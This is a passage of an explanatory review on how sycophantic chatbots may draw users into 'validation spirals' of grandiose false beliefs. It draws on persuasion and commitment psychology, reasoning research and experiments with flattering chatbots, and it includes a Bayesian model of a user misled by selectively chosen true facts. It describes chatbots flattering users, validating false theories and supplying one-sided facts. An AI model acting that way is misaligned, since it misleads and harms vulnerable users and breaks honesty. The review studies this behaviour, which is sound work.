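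Later researchers found a much weaker effect. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, combined the studies published by then and found a correlation of 0.17 between a small first request and agreement to the large one, even under the best conditions. If about half of people agree overall, that corresponds to a rise from 41.5% to 58.5%. The gap between 16.7% and 76% in the billboard experiment corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, from groups of only 24 and 25 people. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication of the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the small request worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

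People may also stop after a small first step. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* contrasts the foot in the door with "slacktivism", in which people make a token gesture, such as liking a post, and then do less. According to the paper, studies of blood donation have not consistently found that a first small act leads to a larger one.

The experiments differ from a chatbot conversation in important ways. They measure whether people do favours, while a validation spiral involves coming to believe something false, and Dillard and colleagues found that the technique works only for prosocial causes. Timing may matter too. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) found the usual effect in every condition except when the same person made the second request immediately after the first. A chatbot's requests also come from the same source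 without delay. But people in that condition probably felt that someone was taking advantage of them, and a user has little reason to resent a chatbot that offers to write up his theory for him. A spiral can also contain hundreds of small steps, while the experiments used one.

### Why a first step might matter

*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) identifies six psychological processes that a small request can set off, some of which work against the others. The most relevant to a chatbot user are self-perception and the wish to be consistent. A third explanation, sunk cost, comes from research on money and decisions.

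Freedman and Fraser favoured the self-perception account, in which people work out their own attitudes partly by watching what they do, much as they would judge a stranger. If so, a person who did the favour for money should learn nothing about himself. Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir (1979) tested this by asking people for a five-minute telephone interview, and then for a 25-minute one two days later. Of those who had given the first interview unpaid, 64% agreed to the second, compared with 33% of those who had been offered $1.50 for the first and 45% of people who hadn't had a first request. But when Gorassini and Olson (1995) measured self-image directly, the people who had come to see themselves as more helpful were not the ones who agreed to the next request, so something else must explain at least part of the effect.

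People want to be consistent, and this can influence them even when their self-image hasn't changed. A man who has told his family that he is close to a discovery may go on defending it because he doesn't want to look foolish. According to Isenberg and Brauer (2022), in *Commitment and Consistency*, commitments bind people more when they are public, active, freely chosen and hard to reverse. Praise for a person's character also tends to increase compliance. From the first evening, a chatbot user actively and freely types out his ideas and is praised for them. The conversation is still private, though, and he can delete it. His commitment should become much stronger once he tells other people about his ideas.

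A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a person has spent and can't get back. It shouldn't affect what they do next, but it often does. Arkes and Blumer (1985) sold theatre season tickets at full price to some buyers and at a discount to others, chosen at random. Those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season.

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) is the founding study of escalating commitment, in which people put more into a course of action because it is failing. Staw had 240 business students play an executive who divides research money between a company's divisions, then invests again after learning how the first investment turned out. Students put the most money into a division when it had done badly and they had chosen it themselves. Those who had inherited another executive's bad choice put in less, although the company had lost just as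 much. So the loss alone can't explain the escalation, and the students seem to have been trying to justify their own decision. Chatbot users whose theories grew out of their own remarks may become more committed for the same reason.

The three explanations lead to different predictions. If self-perception drives a spiral, a user who never tells anyone about his theory can still become deeply committed to it. If he mainly wants to look consistent, his commitment should jump when he announces the theory. If sunk costs matter most, his commitment should grow with the time and money he has spent, whether or not anyone else knows about the theory.

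### Six steps with a theory about tomatoes

In an invented example, Ruth, who runs a small plant nursery, notices one spring that the tomato seedlings next to the radio are taller than the rest.

| What Ruth does | What she has staked | What stopping now would cost her |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a chatbot why the seedlings are taller | Two minutes | Nothing |
| Suggests that plants respond to the rhythm of speech, and discusses it every night for two weeks | Her evenings | Admitting that she wasted them |
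| Names the theory and has the chatbot write a 40-page paper | Her new idea of herself as a scientist | Going back to being someone who sells tomatoes |
| Tells her husband and sister that she has made a discovery | Their opinion of her judgement | An awkward dinner |
| Pays $3,000 toward a patent and writes to five botanists | Savings and her name | Writing to five strangers to say she was wrong |
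| Turns away her spring orders to work on the theory full time | A season's income | Telling her husband why the money is gone |

Her evidence throughout is one tray of seedlings that may just have been nearer the window, but finding that out would become more unpleasant as her commitment grows.

Some entries in the last column are better reasons to continue than others. The $3,000 is gone whether or not the radio helps the plants, so it gives her no reason to continue. She can still put off the awkward dinner by carrying on, which is a real reason not to stop today, although the dinner gets worse every week she delays. By the time she is turning away orders, stopping is harder than ever, even though she now has the most to gain from it because she could still save part of the season.

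She could have tested the theory at any point by growing two trays in the same light, only one of them with a radio, for the price of some compost. A failed test in the first week would hardly have bothered her. By the last step, a failed test could mean that she has damaged her family's finances for nothing, so she has a strong motive not to run it.

Nobody asked Ruth at the start whether she would give up a season's income for an idea about radios. Salespeople sometimes use what psychologists call the low-ball technique, deliberately getting a customer to agree to a cheap offer before revealing the full price. Isenberg and Brauer report that fewer people agree when they know the cost from the beginning. A chatbot can have the same effect without anyone intending it, because no one knows in the first week where the conversation is going.

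### From practical tool to patents

Real users describe a similar progression. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral. The participants came from an online community for people with this experience, and each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. A poster on the study, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, reports that the interviews began in November 2025 and that the number of participants had reached fifteen by 8 April 2026, although the published findings cover only the first nine.

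Participants often began with practical tasks, such as office or creative work. Many then drifted into emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. One first used the chatbot "as a resource tool", but this use turned into "some emotional venting". Several came to believe the chatbot was sentient, and some formed unintended romantic attachments.

A recurring pattern was building a theory or technical project with the chatbot, on subjects from quantum physics and cryptography to conspiracy theories. The chatbot strongly validated the work, and in some accounts it became an "intellectual authority". This makes each further step easier to take, because the chatbot that helped write the theory is now also the expert judging it. One participant described the appeal as a "shortcut to being remembered, and to be seen, and to be discovered".

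Some participants then acted on their beliefs outside the conversation by publicising the work, contacting outsiders or pursuing patents. They also lost sleep and money, strained their relationships and in some cases rejected their families' concerns. Their actions were voluntary, public and hard to reverse, so by Isenberg and Brauer's criteria they should have been strongly binding.

The interviews are good evidence of the order of events, but weaker evidence that one step caused the next. A person who is already convinced that he has a valuable invention will naturally apply for a patent, so the application may result from his conviction without adding to it. The participants also reconstructed the sequence afterwards. Some of them may be people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues analysed.

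Chat logs could help separate cause from effect, since they record what users believed before and after they went public. If filing a patent application strengthens a user's belief, then in the following days his messages should become more grandiose than the earlier trend would predict. Nobody has published such an analysis.

### When a prophecy failed

Committed people eventually run into evidence that they are wrong, as Ruth does when the botanists write back. For almost 70 years, the most famous study of how people respond to such evidence suggested that it would make matters worse.

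Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that aliens sent her telepathic messages. In 1954 she predicted from these messages that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group undercover, along with several paid observers. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that when neither the flood nor the saucers arrived, committed members who had the support of other believers kept their faith, and the group, which had avoided publicity, began eagerly seeking converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief alongside something that contradicts it. He argued that people who have given up too much to abandon a belief can relieve the discomfort by persuading others to share it.

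*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with the researchers' recently unsealed notes and with UFO magazines of the time. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood date. Martin's most important follower, a doctor named Charles Laughead, had published her prophecy in a magazine and announced a book of her teachings. The notes describe him and others "pounding, and forcing" a group of teenage boys to accept that they were among the elect. The group dissolved soon after the date passed. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy.

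The notes also show that the researchers influenced the group they were observing. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry" and thought he had a special spiritual role. When the saucers failed to come, he pressed people to admit it, mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said his own faith was weak and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had cut every bridge. "I can't afford to doubt," he said, in a speech that seems to sum up the theory of commitment.

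Laughead had lost his job over his beliefs, so the speech may have been sincere, but he was also comforting a friend who had begged him for reassurance. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin, who had been in despair, brightened at once and wrote a new message explaining that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off.

If Kelly's account is right, that night fits a validation spiral better than it fits Festinger's theory. Martin's belief was failing until a man whose judgement she revered told her he shared it. Members had also taken the arrival of the undercover observers as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Commitment may have made Martin want to keep believing, but she needed someone else's agreement to do so. A chatbot can supply that agreement whenever a user's confidence drops.

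Kelly slightly overstates his case when he writes that every major claim in the book is false. By his own account, members kept believing for several days, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife ever recanted. Martin's later silence about the prophecy could reflect embarrassment as much as disbelief. Kelly's evidence doesn't bear on the many laboratory experiments on cognitive dissonance.

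The remaining, weaker claim is that some people keep a belief after a prediction fails. Jehovah's Witnesses have survived several failed dates for the end of the world. But two studies that Kelly cites found that the Witnesses recruited less afterwards, and studies of a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group also did not find the surge of recruiting that Festinger described. In the Baha'i group, the failed prediction reduced both membership and conviction. There is little good evidence that a failed prediction itself makes a belief stronger.

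Brooks and Joe Alary had staked their reputation or savings on their theories, yet an outside check still changed their minds. This is encouraging for people trying to get someone out of a spiral.

### Who takes the next step

People differ in how much they want to be consistent, which psychologists measure with the preference for consistency scale. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) gave people this questionnaire and later telephoned them to ask whether they would complete a 50-item survey. Some answered three quick questions about television before hearing this request. Among people with a strong preference for consistency, 66% agreed after the quick questions and 50% agreed without them. Among the others, the figures were 68% and 71%, so the small step made no real difference.

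This is the most direct evidence that some people are more susceptible to small steps, but it is modest. The 16-point gap comes from 104 people, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. People with a strong preference for consistency also started out less willing to agree, and the small step only brought them up to the level of everyone else. If the same were true of chatbot users, people with this preference might enter fewer grand conversations but be harder to get out of the ones they enter.

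In *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001) found that reminding students of help they had already given made those with a strong preference for consistency more likely to help again, and those with a weak preference less likely. A chatbot with memory can give such reminders constantly. If it opens a session by recalling the progress it and the user have made together, a user with a strong preference for consistency may feel obliged to continue, while one with a weak preference may decide that he has done enough.

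Evidence from small requests suggests that people with a clear sense of who they are may be more easily led than people who are unsure. In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure* (Burger and Guadagno, 2003), some students signed a letter supporting aid for the homeless, and a few days later a caller asked them to help with a food drive. Signing the letter made students more likely to agree if they had a clear and stable view of themselves. A person may need a definite self-image before a small act can become part of it. However, this finding concerns ordinary kindness, and a chatbot that spends weeks telling an unsure person that he is a visionary might well supply the definite self-image he lacked.

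No study of chatbot users has measured preference for consistency or clarity of self-image. No one has tested whether the money or reputation users have staked predicts how much further they will commit themselves. Researchers could easily add a scale for preference for consistency to any study that follows chatbot users over time.

Persistence is another plausible risk factor. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2015) found that people who scored high on "grit", or perseverance toward long-term goals, were less willing to give up when they were failing, even when persisting was likely to leave them worse off. When they were losing a game, they tried harder and kept playing when they could have quit and taken a consolation prize. Grit is also useful, since it would help someone finish a real invention. Nobody has measured it in people who spiralled. Their long hours with the chatbot are a poor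 measure of it, because a man who works on his theory until four in the morning may be unusually persistent, or he may be in the first week of a manic episode.

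## Intelligence, curiosity and analytic thinking

The first premise of the protective assumption is that a careful thinker will see the flaw in a grand claim. Some evidence supports this, since people who habitually check their intuitions hold somewhat fewer strange beliefs. But studies of strange beliefs mostly ask about ideas that people picked up elsewhere, while chatbot users are often judging their own ideas. There is much less evidence that reasoning ability helps with that.

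### Four traits

"Careful thinker" can refer to at least four traits. One is reasoning ability, or how well someone solves an unfamiliar problem when they try, which is roughly what intelligence tests measure.

Cognitive reflection is the habit of checking an answer that feels right. The best-known test, by Shane Frederick (2005), includes a puzzle about a bat and a ball. Together they cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The answer is five cents. Most adults can do this arithmetic, and those who get it wrong usually haven't checked.

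Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys thinking. Psychologists measure it by asking people questions such as whether they prefer complex problems to simple ones. Someone can enjoy thinking without being good at it. In Frederick's data, scores on his test correlated at 0.43 with a short intelligence test but only 0.22 with need for cognition.

Openness is a broad personality trait that includes an interest in unusual ideas. DeYoung, Grazioplene and Peterson (2012), in *From Madness to Genius*, found that openness is associated with both intelligence and apophenia, the tendency to see patterns that aren't there, even though intelligence and apophenia are negatively correlated. An "open-minded" user could therefore be a good reasoner or someone prone to seeing false patterns.

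These traits could affect a validation spiral in different ways. The last column below is conjecture.

| Trait | What someone high in it does | Possible effect on a spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning ability | Solves hard problems when trying | Finds more flaws, but also builds better defences |
| Cognitive reflection | Rechecks answers that feel right | Stops to question a flattering reply |
| Need for cognition | Thinks hard for pleasure | Spends more hours developing an idea |
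| Openness to unusual ideas | Takes odd possibilities seriously | Starts more conversations about them |

### What analytic thinkers believe

Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2012) tested people's cognitive ability and willingness to override an intuition, and asked about their religious and paranormal beliefs. People who were better at overriding their intuitions believed less in things like levitation and extrasensory perception. This held after the researchers adjusted for cognitive ability, education, age, sex and politics, so the habit of checking intuitions seems to matter in addition to ability.

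More reflective people tend to believe less in conspiracy theories, but the link is small. Yelbuz, Madan and Alper (2022) combined the studies on this and found a correlation of about −0.19. At that correlation, about 44% of the more reflective half of people would have above-median belief in conspiracy theories, compared with about 56% of the less reflective half.

Another study by Pennycook and colleagues (2015) is closer to what chatbot users face. They asked people to rate the profundity of sentences that a computer had assembled from impressive words, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". People who scored higher on cognitive reflection tended to rate the sentences as less profound, with a correlation of roughly −0.3. Such people might also be less impressed when a chatbot tells them, as ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, that they have "pierced the veil".

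The evidence on delusion-like beliefs is less consistent. In two studies with more than 900 participants, Michael Bronstein and colleagues (2019) found that people who endorsed delusion-like ideas were more likely to believe fake news, and that a lack of analytic and open-minded thinking could partly explain this. But Ross, Pennycook and colleagues (2016) found no association between delusional ideas and analytic thinking in a sample of 558.

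These correlations don't show that encouraging people to think analytically would change what they believe. Gervais and Norenzayan (2012) reported that looking at a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker* reduced religious belief, but Sanchez and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with a much larger sample and found no effect. A long-standing habit of analytic thinking may still protect someone, even if a brief reminder to think doesn't.

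### One-sided reasoning

People tend to judge evidence more favourably when it supports what they already think, which psychologists call myside bias. Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2007) asked more than 1,400 university students to evaluate contentious but factual statements, for instance about the dangers of second-hand smoke. Smokers were less inclined than non-smokers to accept those dangers, and the gap was about as large among the more able students as among the less able.

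In a second set of experiments with over 1,200 participants, Stanovich and West (2008) found that people preferred arguments for their own opinions and one-sided arguments to balanced ones. Neither tendency was weaker in participants with higher cognitive ability, but those with stronger prior opinions were more biased. If the same is true of chatbot users, their judgement will become more distorted as a spiral strengthens their convictions, however intelligent they are.

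These results come from university students, who differ less in ability than the general public, so any effect of ability is harder to detect. Participants in the first study also received no instruction to set their own views aside, and more able people may be better at doing so when asked.

David Perkins and colleagues (1991) similarly found that when people wrote down their reasoning on public issues, those with higher IQs gave more reasons for their own side but no more for the other. An intelligent user with a theory of physics may therefore think of more arguments for it than someone else would, but no more objections.

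Intelligent people don't seem to be better at noticing this in themselves. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described common thinking errors to students and asked how prone they and their fellow students were to each. Most students thought that others were more prone, a pattern called the bias blind spot. Students of higher cognitive ability had a blind spot at least as large, and perhaps slightly larger. Some of them could have been right, since intelligent people do make fewer of certain errors, but students with no blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors. Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) developed a separate scale for the blind spot and found that it was only weakly related to intelligence. People who scored high on it were more likely to ignore advice.

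### Persuading oneself

Arguing for a claim can make a person believe it. Irving Janis and Bert King (1954) had students take turns giving an informal talk in favour of an assigned position while the others listened. On two of the three topics, speakers' opinions moved further toward the position than listeners' did.

Skill in argument doesn't prevent this. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. Debaters came to think that the facts favoured their assigned side, and became more confident in it. Neither an hour of hearing the other team's arguments nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate answers removed the effect. But the effect was smaller than in laboratory studies with ordinary participants, so experience in arguing both sides may give some protection.

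Intellectual engagement, the active effort to develop and defend an idea, might deepen a false belief without any failure of intelligence. Debaters know that a coin toss could have put them on the other side, but a user who defends his own theory has no such reminder, and the chatbot keeps asking him to say more.

The self-persuasion explanation depends on the user producing the arguments himself, but in many spirals the chatbot writes most of the text. Someone who types "go on" and then reads a 40-page paper about his theory is more like Janis and King's listeners than their speakers, so self-persuasion would predict less change in his opinion. If the effect carries over to chatbots, people with a high need for cognition should be more exposed to it, since they're more likely to produce the arguments themselves.

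### Motivated numeracy and its replications

Writers who argue that clever people are especially good at fooling themselves often cite *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, a paper by Dan Kahan and colleagues that first circulated in 2013. Some of the 1,111 American adults in its experiment saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
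|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of those who used the cream, 75% improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the cream did harm. It looks effective because 223 is the largest number. People who were good with numbers were more likely to work out the right answer.

Other participants saw the same figures labeled as data on whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned concealed handguns. In this version, people's politics affected their answers, most of all among those best with numbers. People with weak numerical skills were about 25 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. For people with strong skills, the gap was about 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, looking beyond the obvious answer only when it is unwelcome.

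Later studies have mostly not confirmed that skill makes the bias worse. Nurse and Grant (2020) did find a similar pattern with data on climate change in Australia. But Lind and colleagues (2022), using figures on refugees and crime in Sweden, found that people with higher numerical ability were less biased by their worldview. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans.

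The better-supported conclusion is that ability often fails to reduce one-sided reasoning. The original experiment also concerns political identity, which groups share and defend, so even a solid effect might not have applied to a private theory about prime numbers.

### Experiments with flattering chatbots

The research discussed so far is about reasoning in general, but a few recent experiments have randomly assigned people to chatbots that agree with them. The best known are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). The team first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, then ran three experiments on conflicts between people.

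In two of these, participants imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged each poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either sided with them or criticised them. In the third, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that either defended or condemned what they had done. Everyone then rated on a seven-point scale how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends.

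| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The numbers are differences between the agreeing and the critical reply. Participants also rated the agreeing replies higher and trusted them more. A friendly tone did not change how right participants felt.

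Some of the gap may come from people feeling worse after a scolding, and not only from flattery, because the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, explaining that participants often took neutral replies as agreement.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that "almost anyone can be susceptible", because the effects held after they adjusted for personal traits. The 2025 preprint lists those traits: demographics, attitudes to AI, how often people used it, how many AI models they had heard of, and a ten-item personality questionnaire. The list includes no measure of reasoning ability, cognitive reflection or need for cognition, so the study can't show whether careful thinkers resist flattery. The personality questionnaire presumably covered openness, but with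 only a couple of questions.

The experiments could have missed sizeable differences even for the traits they measured. In the live chat, the estimated effect on feeling right was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26), so the standard error was about 0.115. If the participants are split into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups' effects is about twice that, or 0.23. The effect could have been 1.25 in one group and 0.85 in the other without the difference being statistically significant.

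People who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its agreement. In the first experiment, people with positive attitudes to AI were too, but this did not hold in the live chat. Both differences concern what people think of the source, not how well they reason about the claim.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked about gun control with one of three versions of GPT-4o. One was instructed to validate their view, one was instructed to question it, and one had no special instructions. A fourth group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019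 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning ones did the opposite. People who talked to a validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is a mild form of the grandiosity seen in spirals, and it appeared after one short conversation about politics. Participants mostly thought the validating chatbot was unbiased and the questioning one was highly biased.

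In their third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of facts and validation. Some chatbots agreed with people and gave them one-sided facts, while others only agreed. The facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and the validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation.

This result casts doubt on the assumption that a careful thinker will see the flaw. If a chatbot supports a theory with eight true facts, a reader who checks them all will find no error. To see the flaw, the reader would have to ask which facts are missing, and studies of one-sided reasoning suggest that intelligent people are not much better than others at doing this for a view they already hold.

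A classic puzzle by Peter Wason (1960) shows how this works with numbers. The experimenter says that 2, 4, 6 fits a rule, and people try to discover the rule by proposing other triples. Many guess "even numbers going up by two" and propose 8, 10, 12, which fits. They keep testing triples that match their guess and grow more confident, but the rule is just "any increasing numbers". Someone who tried 1, 2, 3 would have learned at once that the guess was wrong. Batista and Griffiths adapted this task for people working with chatbots in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). Their results suggest that using AI can strengthen the tendency to look only for confirmation.

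### Evidence that ordinary chatbots help

The largest experiment on sycophancy and decisions suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their decision either after talking to a chatbot or without talking to one.

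The chatbot was sycophantic, making 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

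When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the two sides converged less but still ended up no further apart than people without a chatbot. They also note that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the study by Rathje and colleagues. The changes in that study came from chatbots instructed to validate or to challenge.

So an ordinary chatbot answering an ordinary question gives most people enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. This is good evidence against the idea that every chat with a sycophantic model pushes the user toward an extreme. It is less informative about spirals, because the tasks were short, the experimenters chose the questions, and participants had little reason to be attached to a leaning they had formed minutes earlier. A chatbot also has real information about investing, but it can't look up the evidence against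 a theory the user has just invented.

Conlon and Schwardmann found one difference between users, which was that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less. This counts against the idea that heavy users are easier to mislead. But they did not assign people to use AI frequently, and people who choose to do so may differ from others in many ways.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is a later paper that addresses the missing neutral comparison. Its five studies, one of which lasted three weeks, involved 3,075 people and compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Two of the studies added a chatbot that argued back. The studies examined how users approach their closest relationships, so the results are more relevant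 to isolation than to whether people detect a false claim. But the same three chatbots and three-week format would suit a study of grand ideas.

### AI literacy and self-assessment

People can overestimate how well they do with AI's help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 Americans solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. An earlier sample that worked without AI averaged 9.5. In their own accounts, 145 of the ChatGPT users described relying heavily on it, for instance by pasting in the questions and accepting the answers.

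People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was small, at 0.21 in one study and 0.20 in a second that offered a bonus for accurate estimates. Someone whose rating was one standard deviation above average overestimated by about 0.8 of a question more than the average participant. The ratings were also essentially unrelated to how many problems people got right, so better performance did not justify the extra confidence.

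In the second study, people with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions, and the 207 people who worked without AI overestimated theirs by 3.9. AI raised people's scores and their estimates by about the same amount, so it would be wrong to conclude that it made them overconfident.

Participants in the first study rated their confidence at 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. Given one correct and one incorrect answer from the same person, the correct one had the higher confidence rating only about 62% of the time. A user who relies on a feeling of doubt to spot false claims would therefore get a weak signal at best. People without AI were no better at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones.

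Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves, so people who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their test scores. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), which evaluated a workshop on using chatbots for a science task, gives further reason for caution about self-ratings. Students' self-rated knowledge did not predict how well they managed the chatbot or performed, and the workshop had clearer effects on their behaviour than on their ratings. Robin Welsch, one of Fernandes's co-authors, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people interact with the systems. Ms. A, who understood language models well but still became psychotic, would be an extreme example.

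### More ideas and fewer errors

Ability and curiosity could affect a user's risk in opposite directions. Ability should lower the chance of accepting any one false claim, at least when the user has the relevant knowledge. Curiosity should increase the number of claims he considers. If a user considers $n$ false but attractive ideas and has a chance $e$ of accepting each, the chance that he accepts at least one is

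$$1 - (1 - e)^n$$

Suppose that Nadia, a chemist who loves big questions, discusses 200 false ideas with a chatbot over several years and accepts 1% of them. Paul is less careful and accepts 5%, but he mostly asks about recipes and discusses only 20 such ideas. Nadia's chance of accepting at least one is 87%, compared with 64% for Paul, even though she is only a fifth as likely to accept any one idea. If she accepted only 0.25%, her risk would fall to 39%, below Paul's.

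The formula holds only if each idea is a fresh test, but in a spiral, later claims build on earlier ones. A user who catches an error on the first evening may avoid everything that would have followed, which makes ability more valuable than the formula implies. On the other hand, each claim a user accepts and defends may make the next one easier to accept, in which case his error rate would rise as he goes on.

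No study has shown that intelligent or curious people are at greater risk of a validation spiral. The argument shows only that a trait can help a user judge each claim and still leave their total risk unclear. It also explains why we shouldn't be surprised to find intelligent people among the cases, even if intelligence is protective.

An experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers would measure all four traits, then have people discuss a harmless false idea, such as that the digits of famous dates follow a hidden pattern, with a chatbot that praises it. One group would discuss exactly ten claims, while the other could discuss as many as they liked. With the number of claims fixed, any advantage of more able people would have to come from making fewer errors per claim. If need for cognition predicted false belief only in the group that chose how long to continue, the likely reason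 would be that people who enjoy thinking discussed more claims. If it also predicted false belief in the fixed group, those people might be persuading themselves. To test that, the researchers could ask half of each group to write the supporting arguments and have the chatbot write them for the other half.

If need for cognition correlated with false belief at 0.19 in one group and not at all in the other, the experiment would need about 850 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is only slightly more than Cheng and colleagues recruited for each of their experiments.

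## Knowing that the chatbot flatters

The second premise of the protective assumption is that users who know a chatbot flatters will discount its praise. If so, knowing this could protect even people who could not find the flaw in a theory themselves. In a mathematical model, a user who discounts the praise perfectly is in little danger. In experiments, however, many people miss the flattery, and some who notice it welcome it.

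### A model of a rational user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations between a chatbot and an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, unaffected by laziness, vanity or fatigue.

Their example concerns vaccine safety, but Ruth, the nursery owner who thought her radio made tomato seedlings grow, will do just as well. Suppose that her theory is false and that she starts out 50% sure of it. Each round of conversation has four steps:

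1. Ruth states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that the radio works, there is a 70% chance that she says it works and a 30% chance that she says it doesn't.
2. The chatbot privately collects two facts, such as the result of a study and a report from another grower. Each has a 40% chance of supporting the theory. If the theory were true, the chance would be 60%.
3. The chatbot replies with one fact. With probability $\pi$, the sycophancy rate, it picks whatever will most strengthen the opinion Ruth has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
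4. Ruth updates her belief in light of the reply.

If Ruth doubts the theory in her next message, the chatbot will flatter that doubt, because it isn't trying to convince her of anything in particular. Chandra and colleagues call a conversation a catastrophic spiral if she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates from 0 to 1.

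They also varied the chatbot and the user. Some chatbots could invent facts, while others could only choose the more agreeable of two true ones. A naive user assumed every reply was a true fact chosen at random. An informed user knew how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, and estimated the sycophancy rate during the conversation.

| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot can invent facts | Spirals increase with the sycophancy rate, up to 50% of conversations at a rate of 1 | Far fewer spirals, but more than with an honest chatbot at rates from 0.1 to 0.5; they decline from 0.6 |
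| Chatbot limited to true facts | Fewer spirals than with invented facts, but they still increase with the rate | Far fewer than for a naive user, but more than with an honest chatbot at rates of 0.2 and above |

The figure is 50% because a chatbot that always flatters and can invent facts gives no information about the radio, so a naive user is as likely to become certain of one answer as of the other. Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that made up facts at random. It misled naive users too, but less often than the flattering chatbot, because its made-up facts didn't depend on their opinions.

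### How true facts mislead

The calculations below are not in the paper, but they use its settings. For a naive user, a fact that supports the theory is 1.5 times as likely if the theory is true (0.6 against 0.4). Each one therefore multiplies the odds she gives the theory by 1.5, and each opposing fact divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds and hears 12 more supporting facts than opposing ones, her odds are

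$$1.5^{12} \approx 130$$

to 1, which is 99.2% confidence. Eleven would leave her just short, at 98.9%.

Now take a chatbot that always flatters but never says anything false. If Ruth says that the radio works, the chatbot can support her unless both facts go against her, so she hears a supporting fact with probability $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. If she says that it doesn't work, she hears one only when both facts support the theory, with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If $p$ is her current belief in the theory, the overall chance is

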